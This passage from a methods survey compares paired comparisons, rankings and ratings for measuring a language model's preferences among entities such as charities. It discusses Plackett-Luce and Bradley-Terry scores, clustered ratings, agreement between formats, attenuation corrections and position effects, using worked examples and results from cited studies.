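There is no factor for C because it is the only entity left. Each further entity on the list adds one more factor.

Ranking two entities takes only one choice, so the formula becomes e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB). Dividing the top and bottom by e^θA gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB))), which is the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) treats Bradley-Terry as a special case of Plackett-Luce. The same expression gives the chance that A ranks above B in a longer list. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to convert people's rankings of AI models into a win rate for each pair.

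Suppose a model ranks charities A, B and C ten times.

| Order | Times observed | Times predicted by Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 5.9 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1.4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 2.0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.1 |

Maximum likelihood gives weights (values of e^θ, rescaled to add up to 1) of 0.736 for A, 0.213 for B and 0.051 for C. The chance of the order A, B, C is 0.736 × 0.213 / (0.213 + 0.051), or about 59%. The scores θ, shifted to average zero, are +1.30 for A, +0.06 for B and −1.36 for C.

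The ten rankings put A above B 8 times, B above C 8 times and A above C 9 times. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of 30 paired comparisons, where the Bradley-Terry scores were +1.25, 0 and −1.25. The Plackett-Luce scores differ slightly from these because Plackett-Luce uses the complete orders, not only the totals for each pair. Ten rankings of three charities contain 30 pairwise results but carry less information than 30 separate answers, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C.

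Plackett-Luce assumes that A's odds against B are the same whatever else is on the list, which may be wrong if the other items affect the language model's answer. Plackett-Luce also can't describe every pattern of rankings. In simulations, *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) produces rankings that follow Plackett-Luce when the noise in each item's value is independent, and others that no set of Plackett-Luce scores can reproduce. Thurstone's model instead draws a normally distributed value for each item and sorts the items by those values. Gurkan and Bai's *Neural Thurstone Model* uses this method to combine people's rankings, such as rankings of US states from west to east, and gives each person a standard deviation that is smaller for people with more expertise.

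Both approaches need rankings that vary. If A comes first in every ranking, its best-fitting Plackett-Luce score is infinite, just as an entity's Bradley-Terry score is when it wins every comparison. This can easily happen with only five rankings. The median rank, however, is always finite.

### Asking for a number

A researcher collects direct ratings by asking the model to rate each entity in a fresh session, repeating the question and averaging the answers. Most of the evidence on how direct ratings go wrong comes from models that grade texts. Ratings of charities or countries may go wrong in different ways, but both tasks require the model to turn its judgment into a number.

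Models tend to use only a few of the available numbers. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had five models rate political texts from 1 to 9. When Llama-3.3-70B rated how negative campaign advertisements were, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. One possible cause is their training text. Licht and colleagues note that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in one large training set, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. A model that uses only multiples of 5 has 21 values to choose from on a 0 to 100 scale, so if it rates 72 entities, some must tie. If it also keeps every rating between 70 and 95, it has only six values.

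Ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on 13 scales and converted the grades to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the grades averaged 97.4 on a scale from 0 to 5, which leaves almost no room to separate a good answer from an excellent one. Grades for the same answers averaged 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7.

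Individual grades changed more than the averages did. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of the converted grades differed from the 0 to 5 grade by more than ten points. That share depended heavily on the scale's endpoints. It was 16% on a scale from 6 to 7 but 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. One likely explanation is that the model stopped at a round number. On the second scale, a grade of 7 converts to only 80 out of 100, even if the model meant it as full marks.

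There is no reliable rule for choosing a rating scale. A scale with more points doesn't guarantee finer judgments, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' ratings agreed most with people's on a 0 to 5 scale and least on a 0 to 10 scale.

The model may also use the same scale differently from one call to the next. An 80 for Harbour Meals in one session may not mean the same as an 80 for Clearwell Trust in another. A paired comparison avoids this, because any shift in standards applies to both charities. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) scored options such as films and wines on qualities such as emotional depth. They had a model judge pairs because this consistently gave better ratings than asking it for one value per option, though shifting standards are only one possible reason. Averaging repeated ratings removes random drift,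 but not a standard that differs consistently between kinds of entity. Licht and colleagues tried describing what each point on the scale means, but this did not consistently improve on giving the model five rated examples.

### The most likely number or the mean

A model assigns a probability to every number it could give as a rating, but its answer shows only one of them. Suppose it rates two charities from 1 to 9 with these probabilities:

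| Charity | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Meals | 0% | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 7 | 7.5 |
| Lantern Fund | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 7 | 6.5 |

The most likely number is 7 for both charities, so they tie. The means put Harbour Meals a full point ahead. The formula for the mean is

mean rating = Σ n P(n) / Σ P(n)

where n runs over the numbers on the scale. Dividing by ΣP(n) leaves out any probability the model gave to words or other tokens. Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, which makes the probabilities harder to read. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, a researcher can estimate the mean by asking many times.

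Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the mean of a model's probability distribution over answers gives more accurate verdicts than its most likely answer. They gave four models pairs of chatbot responses for which human verdicts were available. The models rated each response alone from 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, or picked the better one. Ties counted as half correct. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of model, format, benchmark and use of reasoning. On RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, with responses rated separately and without reasoning, the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

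Most of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean ratings were correct on 72% of those pairs. Since a tie scores half a point, scoring 0.72 instead on 17% of pairs raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, close to the observed 4. The small differences between means were therefore informative. Using a scale from 1 to 99 did not reduce ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied on 20% of pairs on that scale, which would happen if they bunched on a few numbers.

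Wang, Zhang and Choi also had the models write a short explanation before rating, which narrowed the spread of probabilities. With both scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. Once the model has written that a response is thorough but dull, the rating mostly follows from that text. A different explanation might have led to a different rating, but the probabilities after a single explanation don't show this.

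When the mean was used for ratings, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Skipping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.6 for GPT-4o. The study used one brief explanation per judgment, so it doesn't show how models with long reasoning would do. A researcher who wants both reasoning and a realistic spread of ratings can sample several explanations and average the ratings that follow.

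Something similar happened when GPT-4o ranked responses from MT-Bench, the other benchmark, in lists of six. Its rankings agreed with people's verdicts on 86.8% of pairs when it gave the order straight away, and on 83.7% when it first had to write down a choice for every pair.

All these tests used people's verdicts as the right answer. No such answer exists for which charity a model prefers, so the results can't prove that a mean rating is closer to its preference, but they suggest that ratings which look tied often hide a real difference. Taking the mean also helps less when the model is confident, because if nearly all the probability is on one number, the mean is almost the same as that number. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B was much more certain of its ratings than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

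### What rankings and ratings can express

A rating can show an absolute level, which paired comparisons can't do without an added option to serve as zero. A model can rate all three charities 90 or all three 10, and it can give two of them the same number if it regards them equally. A scale from −5 to 5 makes the neutral point explicit. In Kim and colleagues' tests, using this scale instead of 0 to 5 changed the average grades on the six main benchmarks by less than two points. But the level still depends partly on the scale, so an 85 in one study and a 90 in another may not reflect a difference between the entities.

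The main advantage of asking for a ranking is that it takes fewer queries than comparing the alternatives in pairs. The model also sees all the alternatives before it places any of them. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top alternative is far ahead, and it can show ties only if the prompt allows them.

| Format | Queries for 36 entities, five repetitions | Absolute level | Ties within one answer |
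|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | 3,150 | No | Only if the prompt allows "equal" |
| Direct rating | 180 | Yes, relative to the scale | Not applicable, but two entities can get the same number |
| Direct ranking | 5 | No | Only if the prompt allows them |

Slama and colleagues' five rankings took very few queries compared with the 12,780 answers they collected on pairs, although the pairs covered all 72 entities. Because a ranking takes so few queries, a researcher could repeat it 100 times and fit Plackett-Luce scores to the results. Ratings take more queries than rankings, but the number grows only in proportion to the number of entities, and the prompt is no longer for 72 or 500 entities than for four.

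## Do pairs, rankings and ratings put entities in the same order?

Slama and colleagues found that paired comparisons and direct rankings put entities in nearly the same order. They tested five frontier models from two companies but didn't name them. For each model, they took one order from the comparisons among all 72 entities and another from the median ranks in the five lists of 36. Across those 36 entities, the two orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for three models and 0.91 for the other two. These figures come from the February 2026 preprint. They later published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the abstract on the institute's website also describes the preferences as "highly consistent" across the two methods.

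### The alphabetical control

Two formats can produce the same order for reasons unrelated to preference. For example, a model with no preference among the entities might rank them alphabetically and pick the alphabetically earlier name in each pair. Clerical errors, such as names the model drops from a long list, can make the orders differ.

To check for both problems, Slama and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time asking each model 12,780 times which of two names comes first in the alphabet and five times to sort the same 36 names alphabetically. The orders from the two methods correlated at 0.999 or higher in every model. The correlation between alphabetical order and preference order was between 0.06 and 0.09, no more than expected by chance.

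The models could therefore handle a list of 36 names, and the scoring procedure worked. The gap between 0.92 and 1 must come from the preference question itself. The control also rules out the alphabet as an explanation for the agreement, but not other shortcuts. For example, a model that favoured the best-known names in both formats would also produce two matching orders.

### What a correlation of 0.91 means

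A correlation of 0.91 sounds almost perfect, but it leaves room for many pairs to change places. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the ordinary correlation between them is

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

and the share of pairs that the two methods put in opposite orders is

arccos(r) / π

with angles in radians. For ρ = 0.91, r is 0.917 and the share is 13%. Thirty-six entities make 630 pairs, so the paired comparisons and the ranking would disagree about which entity is ahead in about 82 of them. For ρ = 0.92, the number is about 77. The Spearman formula also gives the typical distance between an entity's two places. For ρ = 0.91 the root-mean-square gap is 4.4 places, compared with 14.7 for two unrelated orders.

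Most of the reversals would involve entities with similar scores. Under the same approximation, if two entities are 0.2 standard deviations apart in the paired scores, the ranking reverses them 37% of the time. This falls to 5% at one standard deviation and almost never happens at two. Similarly, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), when language models judge texts, the pairs that account for most of a judge's inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering the overall order. The order of similarly scored entities still matters to a donor choosing between two charities in the middle of the list.

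The correlation also depends on how different the entities are. If a researcher kept only the 18 entities with the highest paired scores and the amount of noise stayed the same, r would fall from 0.92 to about 0.81. Slama and colleagues chose entities that covered diverse topics, so their result is a poor guide to how well the methods would agree on 36 similar food banks.

### How noise limits agreement

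Some of the disagreement may be random. If a researcher ran either method a second time, the new order would differ a little from the first, and a measure that doesn't fully agree with itself can't agree fully with anything else. Suppose that each score is a stable value plus a random error, and that the errors of the two methods are independent. The errors increase the variance of the scores but not the covariance between the methods, so

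observed r = stable r × √(R₁R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two methods. A method's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the stable values, and it equals the expected correlation between two complete runs of the method. Dividing by the square root gives the *correction for attenuation*:

stable r = observed r / √(R₁R₂)

A researcher who averages k repetitions can estimate R from the correlation c between single repetitions, using the Spearman-Brown formula:

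R = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

The table applies both formulas to an observed correlation of 0.91, with five repetitions of each method and three invented levels of noise.

| Correlation between two single rankings | Correlation between two single rounds of pairs | Highest possible correlation between methods | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
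| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

If single rankings are as noisy as in the first row, the two methods measure almost exactly the same thing. If they have as little noise as in the last row, most of the shortfall is a real difference between the methods. The five rankings and five rounds of comparisons per model are enough to tell these cases apart.

The correction is approximate because it assumes ordinary correlations and averages, whereas Slama and colleagues used Spearman correlations and median ranks. It also treats any error that recurs in every repetition as part of the stable value. If a model always favours famous names, this makes both methods more reliable and raises the correlation between them. A corrected correlation of 1 would therefore show that the two methods share a stable pattern, but not what causes it.

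### Format and wording changed together

The wording of the two prompts also differed. The question in the paired prompt was about positive impact, while the one in the ranking prompt was about what is best for the world overall. A model could reasonably answer these differently, because an organisation may have a huge positive impact and also do serious harm, which would matter more in judging what is best overall. The bottom of the list was for entities that do the least good, so it isn't clear whether an entity that does nothing should rank above or below one that does some good and more harm.

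Another difference is that the paired scores included wins against the 36 entities that were not on the list, so an entity's place in the paired order could depend partly on how it did against them.

The experiment can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the format rather than these other differences. A researcher could separate them by testing each wording with each format on the same 36 entities. If the correlation rose towards its noise limit when the wording matched, the format would matter little. Since both wordings concern benefit to the world, the high correlation shows agreement about which entities do good. It is weaker evidence that the formats would agree on a question such as "Which do you prefer?"

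### Ratings compared with pairs

Slama and colleagues did not ask for ratings. Most research that compares ratings with pairs concerns texts or facts, not a model's own preferences. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close, because it uses the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt tested two sizes of OLMo, a model whose complete training text is public. They asked for the popularity of 2,000 entities on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three ratings for each. They also asked which of two entities is more popular, took the majority of three answers and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. They then compared each set of scores with the number of times the entity appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text.

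| Entities | Smaller model, ratings | Smaller model, pairs | Larger model, ratings | Larger model, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Most frequent half | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Least frequent half | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The figures are average Spearman correlations over the five types of entity. Scores from pairs followed the training text more closely in every row, especially among well-known entities. The correlations are much lower within each half than across the whole set, which is the effect of spread described above. A model can distinguish a famous city from an obscure village in either format, but it orders two famous cities far less reliably.

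The comparison favours pairs because the paired prompt asked for a short justification, which the rating prompt did not, and because the pairs took about 4.8 million prompts, against three ratings per entity. Even so, the result suggests a risk for preference studies. If pairs also follow familiarity more closely than ratings do when the question is about preference, well-known charities will gain from the use of pairs.

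Studies of models that judge texts show that a single model's ratings can conflict with its paired comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had Llama-3.1-70B rate chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two formats conflicted on 23% of the pairs. Many of these conflicts were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, rather than an outright reversal. Their method, which includes taking the mean over a finer scale, reduced the figure to 15%.

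Ties are common on finer scales too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and 67% of the pairs tied. When the researchers showed it both responses and allowed it to declare a tie, it almost always chose one response over the other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings per response and found that when ratings bunch together like this, even small fluctuations between runs have a large effect.

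The weakest agreement comes from models that judge recorded speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested how these models respond to controlled changes in a recording. When comparing pairs, they chose the speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, but they did not consistently rate it higher. On the same items, ratings and paired verdicts correlated at only 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.10 for a specialised speech judge. The formats therefore do not guarantee agreement of 0.9, which probably requires items that are far apart and a model that applies the same criterion each time.

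### Which format is more accurate on known scales?

When two methods disagree, researchers can check which one is right if they have an independent order to compare with. Licht and colleagues used three sets of political texts: survey answers, compared for how much fear of immigration they expressed; campaign advertisements, for how negative they were; and statements from congressional hearings, for how much the speaker was grandstanding. People had already compared these texts in pairs, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to their choices served as the reference.

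The models either rated each text from 1 to 9 or compared texts in pairs. For pairs, the researchers asked each question in four versions, reversing the order and swapping the labels, and averaged the probabilities. For ratings, they took the mean of the model's probability distribution over the ratings. The table shows the correlations with the human order for the largest and one of the smallest of the five models when prompted with five examples.

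| Scale | Qwen-2.5-72B, pairs | Qwen-2.5-72B, ratings | Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Ratings did better in all six comparisons, even though the reference came from pairs, but this advantage depended on using the mean. When the researchers instead used the number the model wrote, pairs gave better measurements. Researchers who record the written number in a preference study are therefore using the weakest of these three methods.

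Licht and colleagues also compared the distances between the model's scores with those between human scores, and the result was less clear than for order. A method that orders texts better can still space them less accurately. For Qwen-2.5-72B, pairs gave smaller errors on fear of immigration and grandstanding, while ratings gave smaller errors on negativity.

Human data give some idea of how much agreement to expect between formats. The order from people's paired choices correlated with experts' direct ratings at 0.77 for fear of immigration and 0.85 for negativity. Both figures are below the 0.91 that Slama and colleagues found, but the two lower figures compare different groups of people, so they also include disagreement between the groups. The human reference also had errors. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs on which it clashed strongly with a model's ratings and showed them to four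 people who did not know which order came from the model. The majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference on one.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used a firmer reference, ranking between 10 and 27 language models on each of five benchmarks by the share of questions each model answered correctly. They then tried to recover that ranking with a judge without access to the correct answers. In the paired format, the judge was given two models' answers to a question and picked the one more likely to be correct, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the choices. In the direct format, the judge marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

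With a capable judge, the format made little difference. Averaged over the benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 put 9.5% of the model pairs in the wrong order with paired comparisons and 7.5% with direct marking. For the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 10% and 12%. The gap widened to 20% and 38% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. Three of the four weak judges did better with paired comparisons. The exception was Gemma-3-27B, whose marking errors happened to correlate with the true ranking.

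A judge that can't answer a question has little basis for marking an answer correct, but it may still be able to pick the better-looking of two answers. Similarly, a model with little information about two small charities may rate both at 75 but consistently choose one of them in direct comparisons. But a consistent choice can rest on a superficial cue. In 58% of the pairs that Remeli and Hardt used, both answers were correct or both were incorrect, and the judge's choices on these pairs still recovered much of the ranking of models. One reason was that less accurate models more often kept repeating themselves after giving an answer. Adding such repetition to the first answer in a pair lowered the chance that o3 would pick it from 65% to 29%. The cue helped because it went with accuracy, but a preference study has no way of checking whether a cue goes with the model's preferences.

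Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten small and medium-sized models on facts about entities. They asked the models to compare pairs, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and to estimate the number for each entity, such as each river's length. The order implied by the estimates was substantially more accurate than the paired choices, in which the models often followed the order of the names or picked the more famous entity. Letting three Qwen3 models reason first raised paired accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not make the choices fully consistent with their estimates.

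As in a preference study, the prompt here contains only names, so the model has to rely on what it remembers. But Lehmann and colleagues counted each paired answer separately, while a preference study combines many answers and can cancel out the effect of order. The largest models they tested also relied more on their own numbers, especially when those numbers were accurate. The tendency may be weaker still in the frontier models that Slama and colleagues used.

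### Why accuracy on texts may not carry over to attitudes

All these tests have correct answers, such as the length of the Danube, so when two formats disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But if a model rates Second Kennel at 90 and Clearwell Trust at 85, then picks Clearwell when it sees both names, neither answer has to be a mistake. The model may rate Second Kennel against other animal charities but weigh dogs against people when it sees the pair, and it could give both answers consistently.

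Bias is also harder to define for preferences than for facts. A model that ranks a famous river as longer than an obscure one because of its fame has made an error. But regularly picking a famous charity over an obscure one fits the definition of a preference used here. A user who wants to know what advice to expect has reason to measure this tendency, while someone studying the model's view of the charities' work would want to exclude it. A tendency to pick whichever name comes first is different, because it would favour any charity the prompt listed first.

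Wang, Zhang and Choi cite evidence that comparing items in pairs makes both people and language models more sensitive to superficial traits such as length and tone. When the task is to judge which text is better, this sensitivity lowers accuracy if the better text is the plainer one. For names, the only comparable traits to control for are familiarity and associations, and these may be part of the attitude being measured.

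*Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, a small experiment, measured models' own preferences in two response formats, though both used pairs. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. With "Do nothing" set to zero, each task's score was positive in both formats or negative in both, so the formats agreed on which tasks the models chose over doing nothing. The scores differed substantially in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap. Part of the difference came from refusals, since both models often declined to choose between two disliked tasks when they could write freely.

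## How much do the order of the options and a forced choice shape the answer?

A language model that has to choose between Harbour Meals and Clearwell Trust may pick Harbour Meals only because the prompt lists it first. This is a *position effect*, a change in the answer caused by where an option appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means asking for the same comparison in both orders so that the bias favours neither option, though this does not remove all of its consequences. Forcing a choice adds to the problem, because a model with no preference may choose by position.

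### Adding a position term to Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model needs one extra number, γ, to describe a position effect. When the prompt lists entity i first,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ)))

The formula has −γ instead of +γ when the prompt lists i second. A positive γ favours the first option, and a negative γ the second. *DIAL* (2026) fits a separate term like this for each language model that judges responses, and traces the formula to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

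Suppose a model's score for Clearwell is 1 higher than its score for Harbour, and the position effect γ is 2. Without that effect, the model would pick Clearwell 73% of the time. With it, the model picks Clearwell 95% of the time when Clearwell comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. A researcher who tested only the order with Clearwell second would conclude that the model prefers Harbour.

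Averaging the two rates gives 61%, which correctly puts Clearwell ahead. But under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 61% implies a gap of only 0.45, less than half the true gap. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps, with γ still at 2.

| True gap | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 0.21 |
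| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

Small gaps shrink more than large ones. If γ is the same for every pair, the average still rises with the true gap, so the entities keep their order and two entities with equal scores still average 50%, but the distances between entities are wrong. Comparisons between models can also be wrong, because a model with a strong position effect will appear to have weaker preferences than a model with the same scores and no position effect.

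Fitting γ together with the scores avoids the compression. In the example, Clearwell's log-odds of winning are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. Their average is the true gap, 1, and half their difference is γ, 2. The method fails when a model always picks the first option, because the log-odds are then infinite and the answers contain no information about the entities.

*DIAL* also gives a condition for separating γ from the scores. Asking about a pair in both orders is enough, but one order per pair can also work if the comparisons form a loop, such as A listed before B, B before C, and C before A. The three score gaps then add up to zero, so the log-odds add up to 3γ. If every prompt lists a food bank first and a dog shelter second, however, a position effect can't be distinguished from a preference for food banks.

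Another approach is to keep only the pairs on which both orders give the same winner. In the example, with one answer per order, Clearwell wins in both orders 26% of the time and Harbour wins in both 3% of the time. Clearwell therefore wins 88% of the remaining pairs, which implies a gap of 2, twice the actual gap. The position term cancels exactly, but the filter discards 71% of the data. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. This gives Clearwell half of the conflicting 71%, so its expected win rate is 61%, the same as with averaging.

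### What an uneven split leaves behind

Slama and colleagues asked about each pair five times, three times in the original order and twice in the reverse. If they took the pairs from one fixed list, with the earlier entity first in the original order, the entity at the top of the list would come first in three of its five comparisons with each of the other 71 entities, and the entity at the bottom would come first in two of five.

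A model that has no preferences and always picks the first option would still appear to have a complete and orderly set of them. In each of the three original rounds, the first entity in the list would win all 71 comparisons, 35.5 more than expected, and score 1500 + 32 × 35.5 = 2636. In each of the two reversed rounds, it would lose all 71 and score 364. Its mean score over the five rounds would be 1727. The last entity would average 1273, and the others would fall between them in list order, 6.4 points apart.

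A weaker bias produces a smaller gap between scores. If the model picks the first of two equal entities 60% of the time, the top entity scores 1545 and the bottom one 1455. Other results from Slama and colleagues also limit how large such an effect could have been. They reshuffled the lists for their direct rankings, so the order of a fixed list of pairs could not have produced the correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 between the two methods. If the fixed list was alphabetical, a large leftover bias would also have made the paired scores correlate with alphabetical order, and they found almost no such correlation.

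The risk is greater when both sets of scores come from pairs. Slama and colleagues used the same schedule when they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. Any order bias left over from the list would push the preference and donation scores in the same direction, which would raise the correlation between them. Asking four or six times per pair would remove this bias. Choosing at random which order gets the extra question would turn it into noise.

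### How often position decides

In *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, Li (2025) asked six models which of two texts was better and told them to answer only 1 or 2. The texts included 100 short poems. When Li swapped the order of two poems, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same number, and so picked the other poem, for about 39% of the pairs. The share was almost identical in three runs, although a temperature of 0.1 allows little random variation.

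Li also estimated an error rate for each model without knowing which texts were really better. Li combined the results from both orders, added up each text's wins and losses, and measured how far the totals departed from the evenly spaced ones that a perfectly consistent ranking would produce. Li then searched for the error rate that gave the same departure in simulations. For GPT-4.1 mini and the poems, the estimated rate was 13%. With separate rates for the two orders, it was 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10% when it came second, so the model leaned slightly towards whichever poem came second.

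These error rates understate how often order matters. If each answer had an independent 13% chance of being wrong, the two orders would disagree on 23% of the pairs (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), but they disagreed on 39%. One likely reason is that the disagreements are concentrated among similarly ranked poems, where a different winner barely changes the totals. The fitted rate is therefore a better guide to the reliability of the overall ranking than to that of any single close comparison.

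*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data in which language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. In 18 of those runs, a model-written text's chance of winning differed significantly between first and second position.

In one case from the same data, averaging over both orders gives a misleading comparison. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, but only 26% of its choices about descriptions by other models. Over all its answers, it picked its own descriptions 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than the other models' descriptions, so it seemed to like its own writing less. Among items where both orders gave the same winner, it picked its own descriptions 83% of the time, two percentage points more often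 than the other models' descriptions. When γ varies between entities, averaging can change their ranking as well as the gaps between them.

Position effects also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Li removed the opening instruction that cast the model as an expert evaluator, the share of pairs with conflicting answers rose by 38% for GPT-4.1 mini, relative to its earlier level, and fell by 6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A value of γ estimated with one prompt therefore can't be relied on to correct answers to another.

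### Labels, answer scales and long lists

In an ordinary A/B question, option A always comes first, so a model that tends to answer A may be favouring either the letter or the first position. A researcher can separate the two by sometimes listing option B above option A. Chawla and colleagues gave each item a random identifier and used both orders, and the models' choices still contained contradictions within a single order. Slama and colleagues asked for the entity's name, so there was no letter to favour.

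Mazeika and colleagues tried seven sets of labels, including A/B, 1/2, Red/Blue and X/Y. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores from the different sets were highly correlated. Their method combines both orders of the options, so this shows that the choice of labels has little effect on the corrected scores, but a model may still favour one letter. In a small sample of pairs on which the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o often favoured A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B.

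Questions with a written answer scale also have order effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions with four possible answers, ranging, for example, from "Very important" to "Not at all important", and then reversed the order of the answers. All five models changed some of their replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries when people answered the same questions. Direct ratings from 0 to 100 avoid this problem because they list no answers.

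Long lists give a model more positions to favour, but the measured effects of position are small. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models picked one of ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, where each response reflected the values of a different group of cultures. Each group appeared in each position almost equally often. The association between position and choice, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.05 and 0.09 for all ten groups. However, these figures pool all the models, so one model's bias towards early options could cancel another's towards late ones.

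*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.047 between a response's place in the prompt and its final rank, across 15,000 rankings of five responses. A response's chance of ranking first varied from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place, compared with 20% if place made no difference.

Five random shuffles would remove most of a position effect of the same size in the 36-entity rankings. An entity's average place in the shuffled lists has a standard deviation of about 4.6 places over five shuffles. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.047 gives a remaining effect of about 0.2 places in the mean rank. Even a correlation of 0.3 would leave only 1.4 places. Position effects may be stronger in a list of 36 than in a list of five, but shuffling handles moderate ones well.

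### Is "always A" a way of expressing indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position effects don't mean a model lacks preferences. They say a model that is indifferent but must answer A or B uses one letter to mean "equal". In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered A in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which is the right result if the model is indifferent.

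They also compared scores fitted with and without combining the two orders. Across a wide range of models, the combined scores predicted choices left out of the fitting markedly more accurately. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality.

Critics argue that if the order of two options can decide the answer, either the preference between them is weak or the question is measuring something else. Defenders of the method respond that order is just another source of variation, which a Thurstone model can include in its variances. That works only if the researcher has balanced the orders, because a bias that always favors the same entity would change that entity's estimated mean.

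The improved predictions do not show whether the model is indifferent or merely biased. Any position effect alters the answers for reasons unrelated to the entities, so combining the orders should improve the predictions in either case. The car example is also compatible with a bias. Suppose γ is 2 and the money's score is 0.5 above the car's at $3,000, 3 above it at $10,000 and 3 below it at $1,000. At a low temperature, the model will answer A in both orders at $3,000 and choose consistently at the other two amounts. GPT-4o showed this same pattern, but the model in this example does prefer $3,000 to the car.

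The two explanations predict different results for other questions. A constant bias affects every pair, so the win rate should differ between the orders even with a gap of 4, at 99.8% and 88%. If "always A" is only a substitute for "equal", clear preferences should have the same win rate in both orders. When the prompt allows "equal", the model should also give that answer for the pairs that previously produced "always A". Li suggests adding a no-preference option in future work.

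Varying the sum in small steps would show how strong a preference has to be to outweigh position. If GPT-4o answers A in both orders at $3,000 and again at $4,000, it can't value both sums exactly as much as the car, because it would surely choose $4,000 over $3,000. In the published example, position decides the answer at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000, so the range of sums where position decides could be narrow or almost tenfold.

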